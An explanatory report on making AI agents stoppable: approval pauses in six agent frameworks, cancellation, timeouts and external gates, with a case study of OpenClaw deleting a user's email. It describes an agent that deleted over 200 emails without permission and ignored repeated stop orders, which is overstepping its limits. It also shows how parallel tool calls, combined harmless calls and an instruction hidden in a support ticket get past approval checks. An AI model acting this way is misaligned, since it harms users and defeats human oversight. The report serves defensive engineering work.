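*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. One suggested cause is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. An output guardrail is therefore still worth having on an agent to block harmful text in its final answer.

Checking every call causes some false alarms. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, ranging from none for Claude to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these alarms were reasonable. In one run, DeepSeek had already found the single setting that the user wanted, then requested the system's entire configuration. The user would have lost nothing if that call had been skipped, but halting the run would have withheld a correct answer.

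### Calls that are harmless one at a time

A check on each call can miss harm that several calls cause together. If the shop's tool guardrail rejects any refund above $100, the agent could still issue three refunds of $80 for the same headphones. Each would pass, and the customer would receive the full $240 without a supervisor's consent.

Cartagena and Teixeira give an example in which an agent queries a list of patients and a medication database separately. Neither query breaks a rule, but the agent can combine the results to produce information it should not disclose. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which attacks that combined harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their own rules applied to each call in isolation, so their test did not cover these combinations.

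For refunds, the remedy is to check the total refunded on the order instead of the amount of each payment. After one refund of $80, another would bring the total to $160, and the guardrail would stop it. If the agent can make several calls at once, the total also has to include refunds still in progress, or two could pass before either is recorded.

Combinations of calls that nobody anticipated are harder to stop, because there is no total to limit. A second model could read the whole sequence of calls and judge whether it is leading to harm, although its judgments would be less predictable than a fixed rule. It would also have to judge before the call that completes the harm. To stop a leak of customer records, for example, it would have to compare the email with what the agent has already read before the agent sends it.

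The shop also has to store the refund total with the order. If the guardrail kept the total only in the agent's memory, it would reset to zero when the customer opened a new chat.

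## Approval pauses in six agent frameworks

If a shop's agent must wait for a supervisor to approve a large refund, the shop also needs to know whether the agent's other actions continue during the wait. Khan tested this in six *frameworks*, the software kits developers use to build harnesses, and published the results as a preprint in July 2026. Five of the six can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action that had started in parallel went ahead during the pause.

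### What operators expect of a pause

Khan sets out four things that an operator would expect:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
3. Resuming the run does not repeat an action that has already taken effect.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

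None of the frameworks formally guarantees all this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and how developers' guides describe them. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, writes that an interrupt can "pause graph execution", where the graph is the whole workflow. A guide on the programming site DZone describes this kind of pause with the words "Nothing happens until a decision is made."

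OpenAI's documentation is more exact. It says the run pauses at the end of the turn, so a careful developer could work out that the turn's other calls finish first. The documentation for Strands Agents, an Amazon toolkit that Khan did not test, states outright that tools running at the same time will all execute. Khan describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to say which are bugs.

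### Testing the frameworks without a model

Whether a pause holds depends on the framework's code, so Khan's main tests use no language model. Each test is the smallest workflow that can produce a particular failure. Ordinary functions replace the agent's decisions, and a function simulates each side effect by writing a line to a log at the commit point. The log shows when and how many times each action took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test has a yes-or-no result.

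| Framework | What runs in parallel | Did a parallel action run during the pause? | Did resuming repeat an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Branches of a workflow | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Branches of a workflow | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Steps that respond to events | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Components that receive messages | Yes | No |
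| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool calls in one model turn | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | No approval before the action | Not tested |

Khan treats CrewAI as not comparable because its human review comes after a tool has run, so it has no pause that another action could bypass. The two versions of LangGraph share a design, so the five failures come from four independent designs. All six frameworks also failed the fourth expectation in at least one cancellation or timeout test.

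Khan is an independent researcher and the preprint's only author. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments, and other developers can repeat the tests without paying for access to a model. But the results apply to particular versions. Khan tested version 0.17.7 of OpenAI's SDK, which has since reached 0.26.0, and version 1.2.7 of LangGraph, while LangChain's current guide describes a feature that needs 1.2.12. Developers would need to rerun the tests to know whether the failures persist in newer versions.

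### How an action gets past the pause

Suppose the shop's agent requests the $240 headphones refund and the confirmation email in the same turn, and only the refund needs approval.

1. The framework starts the refund and the email together, each on its own branch.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and stops.
3. The email branch has no approval request, so it continues, and the mail server accepts the message.
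4. The step ends, and the framework returns control to the shop's application.
5. The application shows the supervisor the approval request.
6. The supervisor rejects the refund, but the email confirming it has already gone.

Khan calls this a *sibling leak*. The supervisor cannot prevent it by answering faster, because the approval request appears only after the email has passed its commit point. Khan varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran in all 20 trials at every length. In another demonstration, a LangGraph workflow sent a real web request that reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

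A LangGraph workflow consists of functions called nodes, and the framework runs all the ready nodes together as one step. LangChain explains that an approval request raises an exception, a signal that stops the node and makes the framework save the run. The exception stops only the node that raised it, so the others in the same step can finish.

Where the developer puts the approval request determines which actions can still run during the pause. If the request is part of the refund tool, as with an approval rule in OpenAI's SDK, the refund waits and only the actions running beside it go ahead. LangChain also lets developers put the request inside a tool. But if a developer makes the approval a separate branch that runs beside the refund, the refund can go through while the supervisor is deciding. Khan counts any side effect during the pause as a failure, so both cases count.

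Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to check whether the failure depended on the design of the small tests. Each had three to eight nodes, including one approval request and one to three actions. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. No other actions ran during the pause: 331 were due in a later step on parallel branches, and 363 came after the approval on its own branch. LangGraph finishes the current step and does not start another until someone answers the request.

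An action that needs approval is therefore safest when placed after the request on the same branch. An action in a later step of a parallel branch also waits for the supervisor's answer, but it may then run even if the answer is no, because nothing in that branch depends on the decision.

In OpenAI's SDK, the shop can give the email tool an approval rule too. The SDK returns all pending approvals together when the run pauses, so the supervisor would see both the refund and the email and could reject both. The application can also resume the run with only some of the requests answered. An approved email would then go out while the refund was still waiting, so the application should collect both decisions before it resumes.

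### Actions that run twice after an approval

LangGraph can repeat actions when it resumes after a pause, because it saves the workflow's data but not the exact point where it stopped inside a node. LangChain explains that when the supervisor answers, the node restarts from its beginning and repeats anything it did before the approval request. This time, the request returns the supervisor's answer instead of pausing.

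Each answer to an approval request restarts the node. If a node charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the order, it charges the card once before the pause and again after the approval. If the same node also asked for approval of the delivery date, it would charge the card three times.

LangChain warns developers about this. It advises them to put side effects after the approval request or in a separate node, or to make them *idempotent*, which means that repeating the action changes nothing further. Marking an order as paid is idempotent, but charging a card is not unless the payment service recognizes the repeat. Khan's tests on random workflows support the advice about separate nodes. In all 1,000 workflows, the node containing the approval request ran again, but every completed action was in its own node and took effect exactly once.

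Three of the frameworks keep a resumed run from repeating completed actions, without extra work by the developer. According to Khan, Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks save the results of completed work with the paused run and can reuse them. LlamaIndex restores a record of finished steps.

A crash can also make LangGraph repeat an action. Khan reported to the project that, in one saving mode, LangGraph may store a finished task's results and the workflow's next saved state in either order. If the program crashes while saving, whether the task repeats may depend on the computer. Several other developers reproduced the duplication, and three proposed code changes would fix the order.

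Even when nothing runs twice, a long pause can make an approval out of date. A supervisor might approve the headphones refund two days after the request, without knowing that a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock and similar facts after a long pause, before the action that depends on them. For a refund, that means rechecking the order's payment history.

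### How often models start actions together

A sibling leak can happen only if the agent starts two actions at the same time. Some workflows are designed to do this, while in others it depends on whether the model outputs several tool calls in one turn.

Khan measured this with ten invented tasks, each offering one consequential tool and two that only looked things up. Each model attempted each task 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool together with a lookup in 14% of the runs where it used that tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but never in a transfer task, while Claude combined them in 34 runs of the transfer task but never in the clean-up.

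The service used to reach a model also affected the results. Through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined the calls. But they also never combined two harmless lookups in 90 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. Their near-zero rates were therefore not evidence of caution. When Khan reached Llama 3.3 through a different provider, it combined the calls in 57 of the 63 clean-up runs in which it used the consequential tool. A newer DeepSeek model, on DeepSeek's own service, never combined them in 975 runs.

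Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the failure, 300 runs per model. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. Whenever a model combined the calls, the action took effect. The same happened when Khan ran GPT-4o on LlamaIndex, where the action took effect during the pause in 121 of 300 runs, and on LangGraph.js, where it did so in 143.

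These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to provoke the failure and the models are not the newest. GPT-4o, which leaked most often, dates from 2024.

Khan's result also depends on the workflow's layout, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, although the models had combined that action only with a lookup. If the approval rule had been attached to the consequential tool, that tool would have waited and only the lookup, which is usually harmless, would have run. The runs are good evidence that LangGraph does not hold parallel actions during an approval pause, but weaker evidence of how often an agent would do harm if each dangerous tool had its own approval rule.

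On tasks that Khan had not written, the models mostly made one tool call per turn. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. About one turn in seven contained several calls, mostly lookups. The models requested consequential actions in 71 turns and never combined them with lookups. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, and Claude did so in none of its 19.

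GPT-4o behaved differently on five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team. It requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan concludes that whether actions run together depends more on the task than on any tendency of the model to act in sequence. That seems right for GPT-4o, but Khan did not report the same test for the other models, and Claude's record on tau-bench suggests that some of them might request even independent actions one at a time.

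These two-action tasks are more worrying because the action that the pause doesn't stop has a side effect. If the team's manager must approve the deployment but not the message, the agent could tell the team about a deployment that the manager then rejects. Tasks often need several actions. In tau-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two consequential actions, though an agent can spread them over several turns.

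Developers can make an agent run only one tool call at a time. Tau-bench's standard agent does this by keeping the first tool call from each turn and discarding the rest. The agent takes longer because it needs a separate turn for each lookup, and the rule does not stop branches from running side by side in a workflow whose developer has built them in.

An attacker can also get a model to request the calls together. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a newer Gemini model in none. In all 121 cases the refund took effect during the pause, again in a workflow with the approval on a separate branch. The low rate of combined calls on tau-bench is therefore weak evidence of safety for a shop whose agent reads messages from strangers.

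### Reports from users and maintainers

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures from other people. Six concerned repetition on resume, five parallel approval requests, and two cancellation. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, but for now the evidence of sibling leaks comes from Khan's own tests.

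It is hard to find any reply to the preprint from the frameworks' maintainers. LangGraph's maintainers had already recognized part of the problem. One of them filed an issue, still open in July 2026, reporting that a node with two pending approval requests runs again after only one is answered. The project had fixed the case with a single request, and in January it closed three bugs that sent answers to the wrong place when several branches were waiting. These repairs help the framework match answers to requests, but they do not make a parallel action wait.

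### An external gate

A framework has three options when an action runs in parallel with an approval request. It can make the action wait, which is slower, let it run, or check each action just before its commit point. Khan built SoundGate, a program that takes the third approach. It runs outside the framework, so developers can use it without waiting for the framework's maintainers to change anything.

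The developer wraps each tool in code, 22 lines in Python, that calls the gate before the tool acts. The gate blocks an action if the operator has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action in that run, or if someone has rejected the action. Otherwise, it holds actions that the developer has marked as needing approval and releases all others at once. The framework may still start the refund during the pause, but the refund tool cannot contact the payment service until the gate releases the refund.

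The gate holds individual actions and does not freeze the run. In the headphones example, if the developer marked only the refund as needing approval, the email would still go out immediately and falsely confirm the refund to the customer. To prevent this, the developer has to mark the email as well, or have it sent only after the refund has gone through.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate, no consequential action took effect during the pause. Khan compared the gate with a workflow in which the action had no approval rule of its own, but not with one that had approval rules on every dangerous tool. Such rules might have prevented the same leaks. The gate's clearer advantages are that it also blocks repeated actions and late actions from cancelled runs, and that the same program works with all six frameworks.

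On 20 tau-bench shop tasks with automatic approval, the gate delayed each action that changed something by only about 1 millisecond, in conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds. It released all 20 of those actions. The agent's success differed between the runs with and without the gate on eight tasks, but on three of those it succeeded only with the gate. Khan attributes the differences to random variation in the models, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing, though 20 tasks are too few to measure a small drop in success.

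The gate recognizes a repeated action by a label that the developer's code supplies, such as "refund" followed by the order number. The label has to stay the same when the run resumes. If the framework issues a new one, the gate will treat the repeat as a new action and release it. The gate compares labels only within a single run, so the refund tool still has to catch a second refund requested in a new chat.

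Khan's tests of the gate's logic were unusually thorough. Random testing exposed a fault that could release the same action twice. If an agent resubmitted a held action without the mark showing that it needed approval, the gate released it but kept the old request open, so a later approval released it again. Khan fixed this, proved that a simplified model of the gate follows the main safety rules, and ran 12 million operations without finding a difference between the program and that model. These checks cover only the gate's decisions, not actions that never reach it.

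Every side effect has to pass through the gate, and the hardest part of installing the gate is finding all the tools that cause side effects. A tool that the developer forgets to wrap can act without permission, and nobody is warned. A call to an invented tool name can also bypass the gate if the harness sends unknown names to a general-purpose handler that the developer has not wrapped. Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs.

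The operating system can close many of these routes. Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could reach only the gate, and an unwrapped tool that tried to connect elsewhere failed with an error. The demonstrations used harmless local actions, so a real deployment would need a way to send emails that the gate releases. Network restrictions do not cover files or memory shared with other programs, which need separate limits.

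The wrapper must also refuse an action if the tool cannot reach the gate, because otherwise actions could skip approval during an outage. An outage therefore blocks routine emails as well as refunds. Actions that need approval also stay blocked if the supervisor never answers, although the shop can set a time limit after which the software rejects them automatically.

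## Cancelling a tool call that is already running

Once a supervisor or gate has released an action, people can only try to cancel it. The cancel request has to pass from a button to the code performing the action, often through several programs. Any of these programs can miss or ignore the request, and some report success too early.

Suppose the shop's agent runs a tool that emails 600 customers about a recalled kettle. The tool sends two emails a second, so the job takes five minutes. After one minute, an employee notices that the email names the wrong kettle and presses Stop. About 120 emails have already passed their commit points. How many of the other 480 customers receive the incorrect email depends on how far the cancel request gets.

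### From the button to the harness

The Stop button is part of a user interface, which may be a separate program from the harness. The interface can stop displaying the agent's work without stopping the agent. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between code editors and agents, includes a cancel request, but a receiver that doesn't cancel sends its normal response when the work is done. If the interface stops waiting before then, the employee sees a stopped job while the emails are still being sent.

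The harness can refuse to start anything new after a stop, provided it checks for one at the right moments. Joshi compares checking once per step, where a step is one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow, with checking before every tool call and every new request to the model. Suppose the model asked to send the mailing, then post a notice on the shop's website, then text store managers. If the employee pressed Stop during the mailing, a harness that checks once per step would still post the notice and send the text, while one that checks before every tool call would skip both. The extra checks add very little overhead, so a harness should use them when the agent's tools have side effects.

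Stopping a run also requires withdrawing any open approval requests. Joshi warns that otherwise someone can click "Allow" on an old request and start an action in a run that has already ended. If a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed model request, the harness may wrongly handle it as another failure.

None of these checks affects the mailing, which is already running. Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, had this problem in a mode that runs one task and exits. In all three trials, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, and the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness waited for it to finish, then exited with the code that normally means success.

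A model that reads such a false report may start the mailing again, just as it might repeat a refund reported as failed. Joshi therefore recommends giving the model different messages for a call that never ran and a call that started but did not finish. The model still has to read and act on these messages.

Crewroom passed Joshi's tests of the rule that nothing new starts after a stop. The tests used a scripted substitute for the model, and Joshi both built and assessed the harness, so the results are weak evidence about other products. One stop test failed once in ten runs for no known reason. Timing-dependent faults often appear in only a few runs, so Joshi's test plan repeats some of the stops thirty times.

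### Why a cancel is usually a request

A cancel usually sets a flag or raises an error inside the tool, which the running code has to detect. Programmers call this *cooperative cancellation*. It lets the code finish writing a file or release a shared resource before stopping, but code that never checks for the cancel keeps running.

Python's *async* code runs many tasks on one thread, a single line of execution. Each task gives up control whenever it has to wait, such as for a network reply. A cancelled task receives an error at its next waiting point. If the mailing tool waits for the mail server after each email, it can stop within about half a second.

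Many tools instead use ordinary functions that hold their thread until they finish. A framework often runs such a function on a separate *worker thread* so that the rest of the program can continue. If the run is cancelled, the program stops waiting for that thread, but the thread keeps running because Python provides no safe way to end it from outside. The tool therefore sends all 600 emails, 480 of them late. Those 480 are *orphaned effects*, side effects that occur after the software has reported the run as cancelled.

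JavaScript represents a result that will arrive later as a *promise*, and a program cannot interrupt the work that produces the result. The usual way to request cancellation is with an AbortSignal, which only notifies functions that accept it. The mailing tool would stop only if its author had written it to respond to the signal.

Khan tested cancellation and timeouts in the same six frameworks as the approval pauses. In the table, a late effect is one that occurred after the framework reported the cancellation or timeout.

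| Framework | Cancel with a worker thread | Cancel with async code | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Async code stopped; the SDK refuses a timeout on an ordinary function |
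| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | The effect landed first, then the error appeared |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

All five Python frameworks left orphaned effects when the tool ran on a worker thread, but three of them stopped the same action when the tool was async. Whether Stop works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the tool, which the employee pressing the button cannot see. LlamaIndex's own cancel command raises an error inside the workflow but does not reach the thread.

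The good results for async code apply only to actions that the program has not yet sent to an outside service. A real refund tool sends a request to the payment service and then waits for the reply. Cancelling the call during this wait stops the tool from waiting, but the payment service already has the request and may still complete the refund.

Khan ranks orphaned effects as less serious than leaks during an approval pause, partly because only the action already under way can still take effect. That ranking is reasonable for a single refund, but a bulk tool can do a lot of damage in one call. The mailing tool's developer can limit the damage by having it check for a cancel before each email. If it checked only after every 50 emails and an employee pressed Stop at 120, another 30 would go out before it stopped.

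### Late effects after a timeout

A timeout is an automatic cancel, so it has the same weakness. Khan uses the term *timeout zombie* for an action that takes effect after a timeout has been reported. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. Both reported a timeout before the action took effect.

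CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline until the tool call had finished, then reported a timeout. The call did no work after the report, but the deadline had not stopped any of it. A developer would be wrong to take the error to mean that the action had failed.

OpenAI's SDK avoids the problem by not allowing its tool timeout on ordinary functions. A developer who tries to set one gets an error while building the agent, and can then rewrite the tool as async code or choose another kind of limit. This is the safest design Khan tested for tools that cannot be interrupted, because the developer can't set a timeout that the software cannot enforce. It is also inconvenient, since many existing tools are ordinary functions.

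In Crewroom, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit, and the harness reported that it had timed out. But the command kept running, completed its side effect, and prevented the agent's turn from ending for 45 seconds.

Late effects are especially troublesome when software retries after a timeout. If the mailing tool had a one-minute limit and the harness retried it once, two copies of the mailing could run at the same time and send 1,200 emails to 600 customers. The harness should treat the outcome of a timed-out action as unknown until it has confirmed that the first attempt ended and found out what it did.

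Joshi describes an alternative for long commands. When a command reaches its time limit, the harness moves it to the background, adds it to a list, and tells the model that it is still running. The harness reports again when the command ends, and pressing Stop kills the command. This way, the agent doesn't lose useful work just because a command took longer than expected.

### How Temporal delivers a cancel

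Developers who want more reliable agents often use *durable execution* software, which records each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a well-known example. Temporal prevented repeated actions because a restarted workflow reused the recorded result of a finished step. It did not hold back a parallel action during a pause for approval, though nothing in its documentation suggests that it would.

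Temporal calls a piece of outside work, such as sending the emails, an *activity*. A long activity can send *heartbeats*, regular reports that it is still working. According to Khan, heartbeats are the only documented way for a cancellation to reach a running activity. An activity on a worker thread that sent no heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had received the cancellation. An otherwise identical activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. A tool on a thread can therefore be cancelled if its author makes it send heartbeats.

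The time between heartbeats adds to the delay before a stop takes effect. If the mailing sent a heartbeat after every 20 emails, it could run for up to 10 more seconds and send up to 20 more emails before detecting a cancellation. A payment activity should check for cancellation immediately before it requests the payment.

In Temporal, too, an activity that exceeded its time limit still committed its effect after the caller had received the timeout. Temporal warns of this in its documentation. It did log the late completion, so an operator could find out from the log what had happened. Khan limited each activity to one attempt in these tests. With automatic retries on, a second attempt could start while the first was still running.

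### Killing the process

Killing a process ends all its threads, and a single thread can't be killed safely on its own. If the mailing runs inside the harness's own process, the employee can kill it only by killing the harness too. If the mailing ran as a separate process, the harness could kill it after 120 emails and continue with other work.

One process often starts others. A command may start a script, which starts a mail program, and killing only the command can leave the other two running. Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS can put related processes into a *process group* and send one signal to all of them. Joshi recommends killing the whole group. A program can still keep running if it has moved itself into a new group, as programs designed to run in the background often do.

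The ordinary termination signal is a request. It gives a program time to save its work and close its files, but the program can ignore it. The operating system enforces the stronger kill signal immediately. Many operators send the termination signal first, wait a few seconds, and then kill whatever is still running. This wait adds to the stopping time, and the mailing tool could send several more emails during it if it ignored the first signal.

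Joshi argues that a stop should end the processes started in the current turn but leave background jobs from earlier turns running. A programmer who stops a failed test would not want to lose a web server that the agent started an hour ago. The harness therefore has to record which turn started each job. The employee in the kettle example also needs a way to stop an older job, since nobody might notice the mistake until the agent has moved on to another task.

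Killing the tool gives it no chance to save anything. If the mailing tool kept its list of completed emails only in memory, the shop would not know which 120 customers had received the wrong message. It would have to send a correction to all 600, including the 480 who had never seen the mistake. The tool can avoid this by saving a record of each email as it goes out.

Joshi similarly says the harness should log any call with side effects before the tool starts. If the harness crashes and then finds no result in the log, it can tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating the call. In some other harnesses that Joshi examined, a tool's process kept running after the harness crashed and finished later. In Crewroom, the command ended when the harness crashed in all three crash trials, although commands had continued after a stop and after a timeout.

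A killed program can also leave a *lock* behind. A lock is often a small file that marks something as in use, and a leftover lock can make other programs wait or prevent them from starting. Crewroom's lock contains the owner's process number and start time, so a later program can check whether the owner is still running. Another option is a lease, which expires by itself, but the program has to check it each time it writes. Joshi also found a brief gap at startup, after the harness had taken its lock but before it was ready to handle signals. Killing the harness in that gap left both the lock and a running command behind.

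### Tools on another company's server

An operator can kill processes only on computers it controls. If an outside mailing company sends the kettle emails, killing the shop's process closes the connection, but the company's server may continue sending them, depending on how it handles a closed connection.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets the rules for cancelling a running tool call in MCP, a standard that lets agents use tools provided by other programs, called servers. If the server is on the same computer, the agent's software usually sends it a short message with the number of the request to cancel. Over the web, the software closes the connection instead. The server "should" then stop the work, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It may ignore a cancel message if the request cannot be cancelled.

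Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules, which cover web connections, a server must not send anything more about a cancelled request. The rules recommend that it stop working on the request but don't require it to. The request therefore won't show the agent's software whether the tool stopped or finished. The shop would have to find out another way, for instance from the mailing company's list of sent messages.

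Over the web, a server must also treat a lost connection as a cancel, so a network fault can stop the mailing halfway when nobody meant to stop it. MCP's July 2026 version removes a feature that let software resume a broken stream of messages. Software that still needs the result has to make a new request, which can resend emails that have already gone out unless the server detects the duplicate.

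MCP has a separate extension for long jobs, in which the server returns a job number that the agent's software uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* states that a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work" after a cancel. The server must acknowledge the cancel, but the job may continue and end with the status "completed". An interface that shows "Stopped" as soon as the acknowledgement arrives may therefore be wrong.

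After sending a cancel request, the extension allows the agent's software either to keep checking the job's status or to delete its own record of the job immediately. If the job has side effects, the software should keep the record and continue checking until the job reaches a final status. Even "cancelled" means only that the job ended before completion, so the mailing could have that status after sending 300 emails.

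Ready-made libraries for building Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers still rely on the tool's cooperation to cancel a call. The library for the Ruby programming language gives the tool an object to check for cancellation, which a long-running tool has to keep checking, and does not end the tool's code by force. The library for C#, also a programming language, passes the cancellation request to the tool and leaves the tool to stop itself.

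The shop's agent might instead hand the mailing to another company's agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an open standard for such exchanges, in which neither agent needs to know how the other works internally. The standard includes a cancel operation but does not guarantee that it will succeed. It also defines an error for attempts to cancel a task that is not in a cancelable state.

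*Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for its version of the A2A cancel operation, says to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The absence of updates does not prove that the work has ended. For example, a mailing agent could stop sending updates while emails already in its queue continue to go out.

Distance also adds delay. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a stop command could take 2.3 seconds. Four or five more emails from the mailing would go out in that time, even if the server acted on the command at once.

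### Withdrawing permission before cleaning up

Stopping every part of a run takes time, so software can first stop accepting anything from that run. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system built on this principle at the chip company NVIDIA. RETIRE works on the servers that run language models and is mainly used when a user changes an instruction while the model is working.

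Normally, the harness cancels the old request and sends a new one. But some of the old text may already be waiting for delivery, and the processors may be partway through a calculation that the server cannot recall. RETIRE gives each version of the run a number and handles the change in this order:

1. The server makes the new version current and from then on rejects any output that carries the old number, even if it is already waiting in a queue.
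2. It tells the processors to stop the old work at the next safe point.
3. It works out which of the old calculations are still valid for the new request.
4. It starts the new version from those calculations.
5. It frees the remaining memory later, while the new version runs.

In 18 trials of ordinary cancellation, applications received a total of 170 tokens from the old version after the new one had replaced it, or about nine per trial. With RETIRE they received none. Nine tokens of ordinary text may do little harm, but nine tokens could also complete a tool call the model had almost finished writing. A harness that accepted them might then carry out an action from the abandoned plan.

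The new answer also started sooner. In a test with a long prompt, its first token arrived after a median of 951 milliseconds, compared with 1,127 for an ordinary cancel and restart. The median saving across paired runs was 17.1%. Stopping the old work faster saved 5.6% by itself, while reusing valid calculations saved 10.3%, so a user who changed the subject entirely would gain less. During normal text generation, the added checks slowed the server by about 1%.

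The difference was much greater when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of 24 interruptions from the busiest two minutes of a month-long record of coding agents. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered 40,499 tokens from abandoned versions, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no abandoned text, and all nine made progress. Because the test used artificial prompts and the busiest period, it shows what can happen under heavy load, not what users would usually notice.

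RETIRE covers only the model's server. Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to the software that runs the agent. If the old version has already started the kettle mailing, RETIRE can reject the model's later text, but the emails will keep going out.

A shop can apply the same order to its tools by first revoking the mailing tool's access to the mail server, then looking for leftover processes and locks. Khan's external gate similarly blocks further actions from a cancelled run. It can stop the remaining kettle emails only if the tool needs approval for each one. If a single approval covered all 600, the gate could not block the rest when the employee pressed Stop.

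## A stop order sent by chat, and the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Someone away from the computer running an agent may have no Stop button, only the chat they use to give it work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent by chat to stop deleting her email, but it continued until she reached the computer.

### The deletion

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before she connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

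The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his blog, with a description of her screenshot. In a note in one of its commands, the agent proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands.

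Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Killing the processes did not depend on the model following an instruction. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly, although a mail service can often restore messages from the trash. Yue's post about the incident had close to 10 million views when Fortune (2026) covered it in March.

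The agent began deleting without permission, and it continued after Yue told it to stop. These two failures probably had different causes, though most accounts treat them as one.

### How the order to wait disappeared

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session eventually exceeds the limit. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the software then compresses the session, a process called *compaction*, so that the agent can continue. The model then works from the shortened version and no longer has any instruction that version leaves out.

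Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction. This fits the agent's good behaviour on the small inbox, but it is her inference, and only the compacted text could confirm it. The agent's apology, in which it wrote "I violated it", is poor evidence of whether the instruction was lost, because Yue had just told the agent that it had deleted emails without her approval, and a model can write an apology from that alone.

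Yue's order to wait existed only as text in the conversation, and it was most likely to be lost when the inbox was large, which is also when the agent could do the most damage. An approval pause in the harness would have held every deletion until she answered, even if the model had lost the instruction. Since she wanted only suggestions, she could also have given the agent permission to read email but not delete it.

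### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop OpenClaw

OpenClaw already had a stop command that worked from a phone. If a user sent "/stop" as a message by itself, the harness aborted the current run, cleared any waiting messages and stopped any subordinate agents, without needing the model to process or follow the command. Sending only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt" did the same.

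The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software recognized a stop order only if the whole message was one of the six words, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. "STOP" would have matched, but the software treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as an ordinary message for the model.

| Time | Yue's message | A stop phrase before the change? | A stop phrase in version 2026.2.24? |
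|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The new version came out within about two days of Yue's post, and Openclaw Newsletter listed the extra stop phrases as the main change. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) do not name her, but her case very probably prompted the change, because the software now recognizes all three of her orders, including the oddly worded "stop don't do anything".

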